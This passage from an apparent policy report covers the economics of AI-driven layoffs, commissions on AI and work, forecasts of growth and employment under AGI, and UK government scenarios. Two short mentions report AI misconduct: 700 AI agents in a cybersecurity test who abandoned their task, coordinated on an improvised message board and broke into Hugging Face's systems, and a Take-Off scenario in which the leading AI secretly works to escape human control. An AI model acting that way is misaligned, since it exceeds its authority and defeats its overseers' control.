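The trap is therefore a poor argument for round-table talks, since all ten firms could understand the problem perfectly and still automate. A binding rule would work, such as a tax of more than £4.2 million on each firm that automates, and only a government can impose one. To collect the tax, the government would have to know how much of its work each firm had automated, which it could learn from payroll and purchasing records. The right rate depends on wages, how much of them workers spend on the firms' products, and what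 happens to people after they lose their jobs. The firms that dismissed them have no reason to record what happens to them, but unions, colleges and job centres might know.

### What would break the trap

The model has one industry, one round of decisions and identical firms. In its basic version, wages do not change and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products.

The most important number is $\eta$, the share of lost pay that workers recover. In the ten-firm case, the trap disappears once workers recover more than half, because the lost spending is then less than the saving of 5. In the fuller model, where each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms automate somewhat too much until workers recover all their lost pay. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect too much automation,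 because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Good retraining would raise $\eta$ and so reduce the problem for employers as well as workers.

The danger is also greatest in industries with many small competitors, which is not where most people worry about the power of AI. A single firm that served the whole market would bear the full loss of 8, so it would keep its workers.

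Other changes to the model have less effect. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate but do not close the gap. Owners could spend some of their profits on the industry's products, but by the paper's formula the ten-firm trap persists until that share reaches about 93 per cent. Better AI makes the problem worse because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others.

Two features of the model probably exaggerate the harm. First, it assumes that none of the £150 million the ten firms pay for AI each year comes back to them as spending by the people who build chips or run data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. Both effects could be real. Second, the firms in the basic model produce as much after automating as before, so the fall in spending only lowers prices.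 Buyers pay less for the same goods, but the measure of loss counts only profits and wages, so it leaves out this gain. The paper also concedes that its measure understates what consumers gain when AI raises output.

There is no sign yet that firms anywhere are caught in this trap. If they were, profits would fall alongside mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain with standard models of competition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, and they present their result as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis. Premise 5 is therefore conditional. If AI displaces many workers quickly and they recover little of their lost pay, competing firms can make everyone poorer, including themselves.

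### Three bodies, and how joint they are

Since late 2025 several organisations have set out to do this joint work. In March 2026 SCSP named the members of its task force with NVIDIA (SCSP, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that promotes free enterprise, and the Urban Institute launched their commission in June. In September they named its members, who include the chancellor of City Colleges of Chicago (City Colleges of Chicago, 2026). The DeepMind Institute opened the same month. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers.

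| | AEI–Urban commission | SCSP–NVIDIA task force | DeepMind Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Co-chairs Gina Raimondo (former commerce secretary) and Paul Ryan (former House speaker), plus 20 commissioners, one of them a union president | Four co-chairs (two senators, an NVIDIA co-founder, SCSP's president) and seven members, including OpenAI's head of US policy; no union | No commissioners; Google and DeepMind executives lead it |
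| **Backing** | Two think tanks host it; it invites philanthropic, corporate and individual money | A partnership between SCSP and NVIDIA | Google and DeepMind researchers started it |
| **Mandate** | Help workers, employers and governments adapt | "Accelerate America's AI leadership" by equipping workers | Publish ideas about a world with AGI |
| **Output** | Policy playbooks, then a final report in 2027 | 10 findings and 19 recommendations, December 2026 | Essays |

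The task force is the only one of the three to have finished. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* sets an ideal timeline of 12 to 24 months for its recommendations to be designed or in force. The most concrete recommendation would apply premise 1. Industry, states and colleges would pool their records in a data partnership, which would turn them into continuous measures of AI use, hiring and wages. The Department of Labor would lead the partnership, and its statistics bureau would run it. Three recommendations would widen access to AI, partly through subsidised accounts for students and small businesses. Six concern education, from AI lessons in schools to paid work placements as a standard part of a degree.

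The remaining proposals deal with workers and sharing the gains. EconoTimes lists paid residencies for people starting their careers, changes to unemployment insurance, special help for those who lose work to AI, and learning accounts that workers keep when they change jobs. An "AI Prosperity Fund" would help pay for retraining and keeping staff on. None of this is law, and no government has confirmed funding for it.

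Between May and December the task force became more cautious about how much it knew. In its final findings, it states that AI has not caused mass unemployment and advises agreeing in advance on the labour-market figures that would trigger more help. The need for coordinated national action was a separate finding in May but is not among the final ten. The recommendations still depend on that coordination. Without industry, for example, the data partnership would do only what the Bureau of Labor Statistics already does.

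The AEI–Urban commission has a broader membership, including the president of the Communications Workers of America and the head of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. It also plans worker panels and visits to employers. But its co-chairs narrowed its task on the first day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026), both rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and Ryan said the commission's entire focus was employment. That focus is reasonable if AI changes jobs, but strange if AGI can do most of them, because that is when people would most need another source of income. The final report is supposed to cover a range of scenarios, so the commission may still have to consider this one.

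Unlike both, the DeepMind Institute does not try to represent anyone. Its managing editor is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Its first essays cover economic policy, the monitoring of AI systems' reasoning, and what sort of transformation people should want. A disclaimer describes them as conversation starters, not Google's official view. The essays are useful for showing outsiders what some well-informed people inside an AI company think, but they do not report how many customers are using the company's models to replace staff, which would be more useful for coordination than another essay.

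### Can companies sit at the table without owning it?

The most common complaint about these bodies is capture, in which companies steer a policy process towards their own interests. Kovac (2026), in *Every Commission Studying AI Job Loss Is Funded by the Companies*, objects that NVIDIA is helping to lead a study of the disruption its own chips make possible. The conflict of interest is real, although the article misnames the NVIDIA executive involved and the "every" in its title is an exaggeration.

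The recommendations give mixed evidence on whether the AI industry captured the task force. Subsidised AI accounts would bring AI companies new customers. The task force also did not settle how to finance its Prosperity Fund. It named revenue from the AI industry as one possible source but gave no amount or mechanism. However, a captured task force would have had little reason to ask for better unemployment insurance, or to mention industry revenue at all.

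*The AI Layoff Trap* suggests a more specific worry about a task force whose industry members all sell AI, as NVIDIA and OpenAI do. The trap would hurt competing firms that use AI, such as call centres or software companies, so they would gain from a rule that restrained them all. Sellers, by contrast, gain whenever a customer automates. Such a task force is missing the part of industry with the best reason to want restraint. The AEI–Urban commission looks better designed in this respect.

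Excluding the AI companies would forfeit too much knowledge, since premise 1 is largely true and they know things that nobody else does. Their experts can give evidence and advice without having a vote. Public money and legal powers would also help. In March 2026 two senators introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set up a temporary commission of Congress. According to congress.wiki (2026), an unofficial guide to legislation, the commission would have a budget of $5.25 million and could issue subpoenas. Subpoena power would let it demand documents from companies instead of relying on their goodwill.

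### Slow, empty or merely repeated

Bodies that need everyone's agreement may work slowly and produce little of substance. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) under a remit that ruled out recommendations, according to their description of the project. SCSP (2025) planned its final report for October, but it came out in December. That delay is minor. The lack of detail about the Prosperity Fund is more serious, because people usually stop agreeing when they have to decide how to pay for something.

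Commissions also repeat one another. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that a federal commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed a Digital Service Academy to train technical staff for government. In 2026 the SCSP–NVIDIA task force proposed a Civilian Technology Service Academy, which would be less necessary if anyone had acted on the first proposal. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports that Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds, who co-chair the task force, are sponsoring the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would create another commission.

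A narrower group can make a more specific proposal. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to support workers through an AI Horizon Fund. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from his office, includes praise from the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and the civil rights leader Al Sharpton. The bill specifies who would pay, which the task force did not. That also gives those companies a reason to lobby against it, and Congress has passed neither plan.

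Consensus seems most useful for slow, dull work that has to survive a change of government, such as building a statistical system. It may be worth spending a couple of years winning over both parties for that kind of work. Consensus is poorly suited to the layoff trap, because a proposal to tax automation that had to satisfy every company on a panel would probably become too weak to change anyone's decision.

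Under deep uncertainty, several independent bodies might do better than one grand partnership, because they can act on different guesses and expose each other's mistakes. But the American bodies are less independent than they look, because they share people. Raimondo co-chairs the AEI–Urban commission, sat on the SCSP–NVIDIA task force and runs RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit whose partners, according to Fortune (2026), include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Ryan advises RAISE US, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is on all three bodies.

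A standard formula shows how much this overlap could matter. If $n$ groups make errors of the same typical size with correlation $\rho$, averaging their views is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent ones. With three groups and a correlation of 0.8, which is an invented figure, the answer is about 1.15. Three reports that agreed would then be hardly more convincing than one.

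Diverse views would have to come from different people. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has a committee on labour and the economy. Its members include Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union; the economist Korinek, whose equations appeared earlier; and representatives of the World Bank and an African policy institute. A group like that might well disagree with a panel of former American officials. Independent bodies are useful for working out what is happening and what might help. But ten firms in a trap need a single rule that binds all of them, so at some point a legislature has to take over from the separate bodies.

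### Does preparing for AGI help to build it?

Some people think that AGI should not be built, or not soon. To them, a commission on how workers can adapt treats the question of whether to build it as settled. People who see senators and professors preparing for AGI may conclude that it is inevitable and being managed responsibly, and companies can point to the preparations when someone asks them to slow down.

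The bodies' own statements partly support this objection. The task force's mission is to speed up American leadership in AI. The DeepMind Institute's introduction begins "As we near AGI", which presents the company's own plans as if they were outside its control. Weyl and colleagues, who want far more spent on preparing society, say they do not aim to temper enthusiasm for AI.

Yet declining to prepare would not stop anyone from building AGI. Even in a country that rejected AGI, translators and programmers could have to compete with systems built elsewhere, and they would need help whatever their government thought of the technology. Preparation can also strengthen the case against building AGI, because a legislature needs an estimate of how many people would lose their pay, and for how long, before it can decide that the harm would be too great.

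Whether a body legitimises AGI depends a good deal on what it is allowed to recommend. If it can propose only training and benefits, it will make faster automation look settled, even if its members privately have doubts. Its remit could instead include recommending slower deployment in some industries. Business members need not see that as hostile, since in the ten-firm case each firm would be £3 million a year better off if something stopped all of them from automating.

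## Forecasts of what AGI would do to growth, work and wealth

Legislators can find many forecasts of how many people AGI would put out of work, but the forecasts differ widely. Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth also vary, from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to total growth of more than 15 per cent a year. Different methods explain some of that spread, but more of it comes from a handful of assumptions that are fairly easy to state.

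### How people produce the numbers

The simplest way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to ask many experts. The 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier had 2,778 respondents, whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to Sarma and colleagues, a similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. Rephrasing the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Experts may also tend to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the evidence for this comes from a small collection of old predictions.

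A forecasting panel asks a relatively small group of people to study background data, give probabilities and write down their reasons. Organisers often include superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on questions about politics and world events. Those records come mostly from questions that are settled within a year or so. In one tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion, so skill at short-range questions may not carry over to longer-range ones.

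Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who submits one, and some markets let people bet money. They react to news faster than an annual survey can, but market prices are hard to interpret when the question is about the distant future. At 4 per cent interest, £1 paid in 2045 is worth about 47p today, so a trader who is 90 per cent sure that AGI will exist by then should pay no more than about 43p for a contract that pays £1 if it does. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think the trader has serious doubts. Platforms also have to define AGI in terms that somebody can check, which usually makes the target easier to reach and the forecast date earlier.

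To forecast with an economic model, an economist writes equations for how AI affects production, chooses values for inputs such as the speed of adoption, and calculates the results. Even a correct calculation can produce a useless forecast if those values are wrong.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed panel on the subject. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

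The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance programmer and paralegal, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

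The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents judged how widely people would use it. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The rapid scenario includes physical work, so it goes beyond RAND Europe's definition of AGI.

Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance on average, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 per cent and the public 18.1 per cent. Respondents forecast the economy twice, first based on everything they believed and then assuming that rapid progress had happened (a conditional forecast). In the table, "AI experts" combines company staff and policy researchers, growth is the annual average for the five years before the date, and brackets show the typical respondent's 10th to 90th percentile range.

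| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth, 2050, if progress is rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
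| Labour force participation, 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% (45.5–61) | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6 per cent in the United States in January 2025. The annual rate was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Under rapid progress, the economists also expect the richest tenth of American households to increase their share of the country's wealth from 71.2 per cent in 2023 to 75 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2050. Their share was last at 80 per cent in 1939.

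Under the economists' rapid forecasts, the American economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 than under their ordinary forecasts, because an extra percentage point of growth compounds. The 3.5 per cent growth in the rapid forecasts is still slower than the 1951 to 1973 average of just over 4 per cent.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs. Labour force participation falls by 7 points by 2050 in their rapid scenario, from 62 per cent to 55, and by 2.8 points in the slow one. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. Among 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which they round down. The slow scenario also includes a fair amount of AI, so subtracting it probably understates AI's effect. The figure also leaves out people who have lost a job and are looking for another, because they count as participating.

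The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey, and its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the respondents "leading economists". That is generous, because only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3 per cent finished. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for length of career and region, which made little difference, but weighting cannot show what the other 97 per cent think.

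### A calm median and a wide range

The economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet they forecast growth of 2.5 per cent, barely above the recent average. Their most common explanation was slow diffusion, the argument Narayanan and Kapoor make. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of electricity, chips and data centres.

Part of the oddity comes from the use of medians. Suppose a forecaster sees a 14 per cent chance of 10 per cent annual growth and otherwise expects 2 per cent. Her median forecast is 2 per cent, the same as that of a colleague who thinks fast growth is impossible, but her average forecast is 3.1 per cent. A finance ministry that plans around the median would treat the two forecasters as agreeing.

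A typical economist thought that labour-force participation under rapid AI progress could be anywhere from 45.5 to 61 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' answers, so that the combined forecast reflects disagreement between economists as well as each one's own uncertainty. The pooled forecast gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45 per cent, which would mean tens of millions of people out of the labour force.

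Some details of the economists' forecasts are hard to believe. Under rapid progress, they expect blue-collar jobs to shrink to 8 per cent of the labour force while white-collar jobs hold steady at about a fifth, even though the scenario includes software that outperforms every paralegal and clerk, as well as robots. Superforecasters expect the white-collar share to drop to 16 per cent.

### What the economists disagree about

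The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about whether very capable AI is coming. Karger and colleagues tested this and found the reverse. An overall forecast has two ingredients, the probability of each scenario and the growth expected within it:

$$g = p_{\text{slow}}\,g_{\text{slow}} + p_{\text{moderate}}\,g_{\text{moderate}} + p_{\text{rapid}}\,g_{\text{rapid}}$$

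A variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in forecasts comes from the probabilities and how much from the growth rates. For long-run outcomes, most of the spread came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 per cent. As a rough illustration, if rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 per cent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If two economists both put the chance at 14 per cent, but one thinks rapid progress would add nothing to growth and the other thinks it would add four points, their forecasts differ by 0.56 points.

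The result depends partly on the survey's scenarios, which stopped at 2030 and left out adoption. Two economists who disagreed about how fast hospitals would buy AI systems, or about what AI could do in 2040, would therefore appear to disagree about its economic effects. Still, the result suggests that economists will keep disagreeing even as impressive new models appear, though evidence about how firms use those models might settle the disagreement.

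### From marginal to explosive growth

Cautious estimates usually come from a multiplication:

$$\text{gain} \approx \text{share of work AI can do} \times \text{share of it where firms use AI} \times \text{saving}$$

With invented values of 20, 25 and 15 per cent, productivity rises by 0.75 per cent. Over ten years, that is about 0.075 percentage points a year, close to the 0.07 that the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024. He judged that most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value or beyond what it could do reliably. Doubling all three values, which leaves each of them plausible, gives 6 per cent, or about 0.6 points a year, within the range of 0.5 to 1.3 that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in the same year.

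Forecasts of explosive growth do require different beliefs, starting with which AI to model. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI that then improves itself. They add that AI researchers generally expect AGI but few economists do. However, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey stayed cautious even when told to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks, which suggests that doubts about AGI don't fully explain their caution.

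The next assumption concerns the work that only people can do, which can cap output across the economy much as it did in Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Suppose that AI makes every task it can do virtually free, and that people carry on with the rest exactly as before. With that elasticity, output can grow at most by a factor of

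$$\frac{1}{s}$$

where $s$ is the share of spending that goes on work only people can do. If $s$ is a half, output can double. If it is a tenth, output can grow tenfold, and if it is zero there is no ceiling. (Displaced workers who move into the remaining tasks raise the ceiling, to fourfold when $s$ is a half.) A small disagreement about the last few tasks can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about growth. Robots matter for the same reason, because without them most physical work stays in $s$.

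Forecasts also differ on how much AI would raise growth by speeding up research. If AI automates the discovery of new ideas, each discovery can speed up the next, and in some models growth then keeps accelerating. In Korinek and colleagues' model, research still depends on physical work such as running experiments, and automating research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. They say this is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

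Their paper is useful because it applies different assumptions to one set of equations. With modest assumptions, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, a little above Acemoglu's estimate. Middling assumptions give 8.3 per cent, in line with the forecasts banks and consultancies made in 2023. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32 per cent higher and growing at 15 per cent a year, labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, financial crises, and the fall in spending central to *The AI Layoff Trap*.

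Restrepo (2025) works out what happens in the long run if computers can do all economically valuable work. Growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This does not have to mean poverty wages, because labour's share can shrink simply because other income grows. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take explosive growth seriously, put the odds of it at about 50 per cent by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They list regulation and physical limits among the things that could prevent it.

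### Why wages might fall before jobs do

All these estimates depend on what AI can do, which tests usually measure one system at a time. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) think a single system is the wrong unit to measure, because competition is between firms, which are teams. They make this argument in the essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, which the DeepMind Institute also lists as "The Economics of Intelligence", and set out the mathematics in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

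Their model separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others. More competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefits of dividing up the work. In their worked example, the best size for a firm is

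$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

where $c$ is the average coordination score of its members. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of 6 and a score of 0.99 gives 174. Above 1 there is no best size, since a bigger firm always produces more per worker, and a single AI firm could take over a large market.

The example has fourteen workers. Six are coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six are writers with the opposite scores, and two are coordinators who are poor at both tasks but good at getting people to work together. Productivity is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is low if either skill is low, so a coder working alone has a productivity of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill and has a productivity of 5. An AI system that scored 3 for both would be more productive than any of the fourteen working alone, but less productive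 than such a team. This may partly explain why AI can do so well on tests while the economy hardly changes.

| AI's abilities | What happens to the fourteen workers |
|---|---|
| **Minimal AGI:** matches the average person at tasks and coordination | All keep working. Coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| **Supercompetent AI:** beats everyone at tasks, but coordinates no better than before | All keep working, for 0.39 (coders and writers) or 0.48 (coordinators) |
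| **Supercooperative AI:** passes the coordination threshold without beating the best people at every task | One AI firm takes over the large market. Coders and writers still work in a small one, but some coordinators lose their jobs |
| **Superintelligence:** beats everyone at tasks and passes the coordination threshold | Coders and writers still work in the small market. The coordinators lose their jobs |

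Pay falls before jobs disappear because a coder earning 4.15 in this example would accept anything above 0.25, the value of not working. She earns that premium because coders are scarce and customers want more than they can produce. Firms can copy AI as often as they like for the price of the computing, which lowers the price of what she makes and shrinks her premium. She has no reason to leave until the premium is gone, but then jobs can disappear all at once. In a second version of the example, where not working is worth 1, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones when AI's coordination rises past about 0.85, and the number of coders and writers in work drops from twelve to zero.

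Imas gives "wages before market structure or employment" as one of the project's two main lessons. This order assumes that wages can fall freely. In a model by Korinek and colleagues, employers are slow to cut pay, and the slower the cuts, the more of the damage appears as lost jobs. Early evidence does not favour the view that wages are affected first either. One American study that Karger and colleagues cite found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others, while wages in those occupations rose. A Danish study found a similar decline but could not link it to firms' use of AI, so something other than AI may be the cause.

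The other lesson, that people should watch how well AI agents work together, looks sounder. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. They also count a July 2026 episode as a coordination failure. Agents in a cybersecurity test improvised a message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents had abandoned their assignment, but an organised break-in by 700 of them suggests that AI agents may coordinate better than the test results imply.

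### When AGI might arrive

The conditional forecasts matter sooner if AGI is close. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Digg (2026) reports that his co-founder Legg sees a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates from a panel the institute polled in April and May.

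| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, April 2026 | The first "general AI system", by the platform's criteria | 2032 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it comes this century |
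| Median expert on the panel | The same | 2050, if it comes this century |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions in the middle column. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat the top professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single profession where AI falls short could delay it for years. Legg's milestone is much easier to reach. If he defines it as *Organizing Intelligence* does, he is forecasting a world in which, at least in the worked example, everyone still has a job and earns less. But Hassabis's definition is about as demanding as the panel's, and his date is some twenty years earlier. He knows more than most of the panel about what is being built, and he also runs a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near.

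Nearly every kind of forecast now gives an earlier date for AGI than it once did. O'Neill and colleagues note that users of the Metaculus platform gave a date of 2062 in 2020. That same year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a date of around 2050 by asking when developers could afford enough computing power to match the human brain. Later analyses using similar models and newer data give about 2030.

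Individual forecasters sometimes move the other way. Kokotajlo, the co-author of *AI 2027*, shifted his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also listed "huge weaknesses" in their old method, which extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be before a company could do without its programmers. They now prefer to measure and extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

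### How earlier forecasts turned out

AGI has not happened yet, so no one has a track record of forecasting it. An analysis of 95 old predictions of human-level AI found that experts' dates closely resembled those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues also complain that outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the influential models or find where they fail. They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general movement towards earlier dates, as highly robust. They give low ratings to specific dates and to forecasts of economic impact, which include every growth figure in this section.

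Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that the industry planned around, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of AGI attract investment, which buys computing power and may bring AGI closer. A forecast of mass unemployment could instead prove wrong because a government acted on it and prevented the job losses. It would then be hard to tell whether the forecast had been mistaken from the start.

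There is some evidence on the accuracy of shorter-range predictions, but it is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months generally took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for prominent optimists. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

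Five predictions chosen because they were prominent are weak evidence, but their record is compatible with Todd's results. Todd mostly scored forecasts of what AI can do, while the predictions about radiologists and the workforce were about what employers would do with it. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was likewise right about capabilities and wrong about how they would be used.

If Todd's results are a guide, the 14 per cent probability the economists gave to rapid AI progress is probably too low. Raising it to 50 per cent and keeping their other answers the same would lift their expected growth for 2050 from 2.5 to about 2.9 per cent, if medians are treated as averages. Anyone who expects much faster growth than that also has to think the economists are wrong about what such AI would do, and nobody's forecasts on that question have been tested.

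## Scenarios and crisis games

A typical economist in the forecasting survey thought that, if AI progress is rapid, between 45.5 and 61 per cent of American adults might be working or looking for work in 2050. That range is too wide to be much help to an official deciding how many college places to fund. She could wait for a better forecast, or she could test how a plan would do at 45.5 per cent, at 61 per cent, and in a few futures that differ in other ways.

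A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners write without assigning it a probability. In a crisis game, people make decisions within a scenario, usually under time pressure.

### From 32 combinations to five futures

The Government Office for Science built its first scenarios for AI in 2030 during 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. Officials began by listing critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can settle yet. They chose five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each they described two outcomes for 2030, both extreme but plausible. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give

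$$2^5 = 32$$

combinations, which is far too many for anyone to plan with.

To narrow down the 32 possible futures, officials used morphological analysis, a technique for problems that have many parts and can't be reduced to equations. They compared outcomes two at a time rather than judging each future as a whole. The ten outcomes make 40 pairs, excluding each outcome paired with its own opposite. Each pair appears in 8 of the 32 futures, so ruling out one pair removes a quarter of them. For example, if officials decide that businesses would never rely heavily on AI that nobody can control, they can discard every future with both features.

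This left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely, and officials wrote those up as narratives.

For the June 2026 edition, officials separated job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, each scored from 1 to 5. A company can use AI everywhere without laying anyone off, so a single score for both had hidden the extent of job losses, which many readers most wanted to know. Officials also moved shortages of data and computing power under capability, because those shortages limit what AI can do.

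| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Jobs displaced | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 marks the lowest outcome that officials thought plausible for 2030, which can still be high. Slow Burn scores 1 for capability, yet AI writes nearly all code in that scenario. The scores are also rough, since the document's main text gives Slow Burn a 3 for access and an annex gives it a 2.

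In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and specialised data run short. A market correction that year also slows economic growth, and businesses keep tight control over AI. Progress slows in Open Frontier too, because conflict disrupts the supply of chips, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best ones. This helps small firms, but it also helps criminals, who can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks.

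In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, unemployment is stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, UK unemployment reaches recession levels, and a fall in consumer spending wipes out nearly all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. Growth matches the post-war boom, but millions are out of work, and the leading AI system, which runs critical infrastructure, secretly works to escape human control.

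By RAND Europe's definition, AGI arrives in the last three.

### The same AI, with and without the job losses

Officials describe the AI in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios in almost the same words, but workers fare differently because the surrounding conditions differ. In Augmented Growth, computing power is scarce enough that organisations ration it, and the law and people's preferences keep humans involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a person, and companies that hesitate to adopt AI lose business to start-ups that use it. These differences are close to what the surveyed economists disagreed about most.

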